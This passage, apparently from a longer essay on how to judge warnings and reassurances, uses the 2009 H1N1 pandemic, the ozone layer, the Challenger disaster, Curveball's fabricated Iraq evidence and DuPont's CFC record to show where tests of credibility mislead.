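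A new flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. Early reports from Mexico suggested that it killed an unusual number of young adults, though nobody knew how many mild cases had gone uncounted. Laboratories shared the virus's genetic sequence within days, so outsiders could confirm that it was new. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. Its criteria depended on how widely a virus had spread, and its director-general, Margaret Chan, said the same day that she expected this pandemic to be moderate. Many listeners presumably associated the word "pandemic" with the deadly flu of 1918.

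As better figures came in, some officials changed their advice. In July the British government told hospitals to plan for up to 65,000 deaths. It reduced this worst case to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. Other governments had already ordered vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses, partly because planners expected everyone to need two. One dose turned out to be enough, and France vaccinated fewer than 6 million people.

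The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, held an inquiry after the German politician Wolfgang Wodarg accused drug companies of influencing the WHO. In the inquiry's report, the British MP Paul Flynn criticised wasted money, unjustified fear and a serious lack of openness. The WHO had kept secret the names of the experts who advised it on the declaration. Makers of flu drugs had also paid some of the scientists behind its earlier guidance on pandemics. In 2011, a panel that reviewed the WHO's conduct also criticised the secrecy but found no evidence that commercial interests had affected the WHO's decisions.

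Flynn's complaint about secrecy is sound, and anyone could have made it in June 2009. His complaint about unjustified fear relies more on hindsight. In April, a new virus was spreading fast and young adults were reported to have died, which was good reason to prepare. By the autumn, after a fairly ordinary winter in the southern hemisphere, there was much less reason to keep buying vaccine for nearly everyone.

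### Where the tests mislead

In 1984, someone following the scientific estimates closely would have become less worried about the ozone layer. The research was honest and open, and scientists had rightly lowered their estimates. But they had missed the chemistry on the surface of ice clouds that was already destroying ozone over Antarctica. A warning can therefore pass these tests and still be much too mild.

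They also favour people who can show their evidence. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold could stop the rubber seals from working. Six months earlier, Boisjoly had warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Outsiders couldn't check these warnings because they didn't know about them. Intelligence agencies and scientists who study dangerous pathogens also sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Treating every secret warning as false would therefore be a mistake, though not as bad as believing a government because it says its proof is secret.

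Sacrifice is poor evidence that a belief is true. Some of Martin's followers left their jobs and gave away their possessions before the exact date they had named for the end of the world. Tony Blair risked his position as British prime minister over Iraq. People who know that the public looks for sacrifice may also arrange a small one.

Agreement is misleading when it comes from a shared source. In 2003, several governments believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Investigators later found that much of the evidence came from one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story. Treating each government as a separate source would have meant counting his story several times.

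Judging a warning by who profits from it can also lead people to reject a justified one. The people best able to find faulty dates in old programs were often the ones selling repairs. The chemical company DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits on them in 1986, when it was also developing substitutes. Anyone who rejected the Montreal agreement because DuPont had found a way to profit from it would have been rejecting good atmospheric science.

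### Manufactured reassurance

People can also manufacture calm. Garland reports that Cohen identified three forms of denial in governments: nothing happened; something happened but it isn't what you think; or it happened and wasn't really so bad. Tobacco companies produced doubt for decades. In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be harmful, then spent years disputing what counted as such evidence.

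The same six questions apply to a reassuring claim. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the accident. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still about 79% (0.99 to the 24th power). The safe flights were likely under either estimate, so they gave little reason to prefer the managers' much lower one.

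It fails other tests too. The engineers who knew the machine best disagreed with it, and it suited people who had a launch schedule to keep. Several earlier flights had returned with damaged seals, which should have prompted a revision, but the managers took the safe landings as a sign that the damage was acceptable.

When neither the warning nor the reassurance passes, Price would put the heavier burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does more harm than wrongly delaying a launch. Thiokol's managers reversed that burden the night before the Challenger launch. They first recommended a delay, then overruled their engineers after NASA objected. Boisjoly later testified that engineers normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that this time his superiors had expected them to prove it was unsafe.
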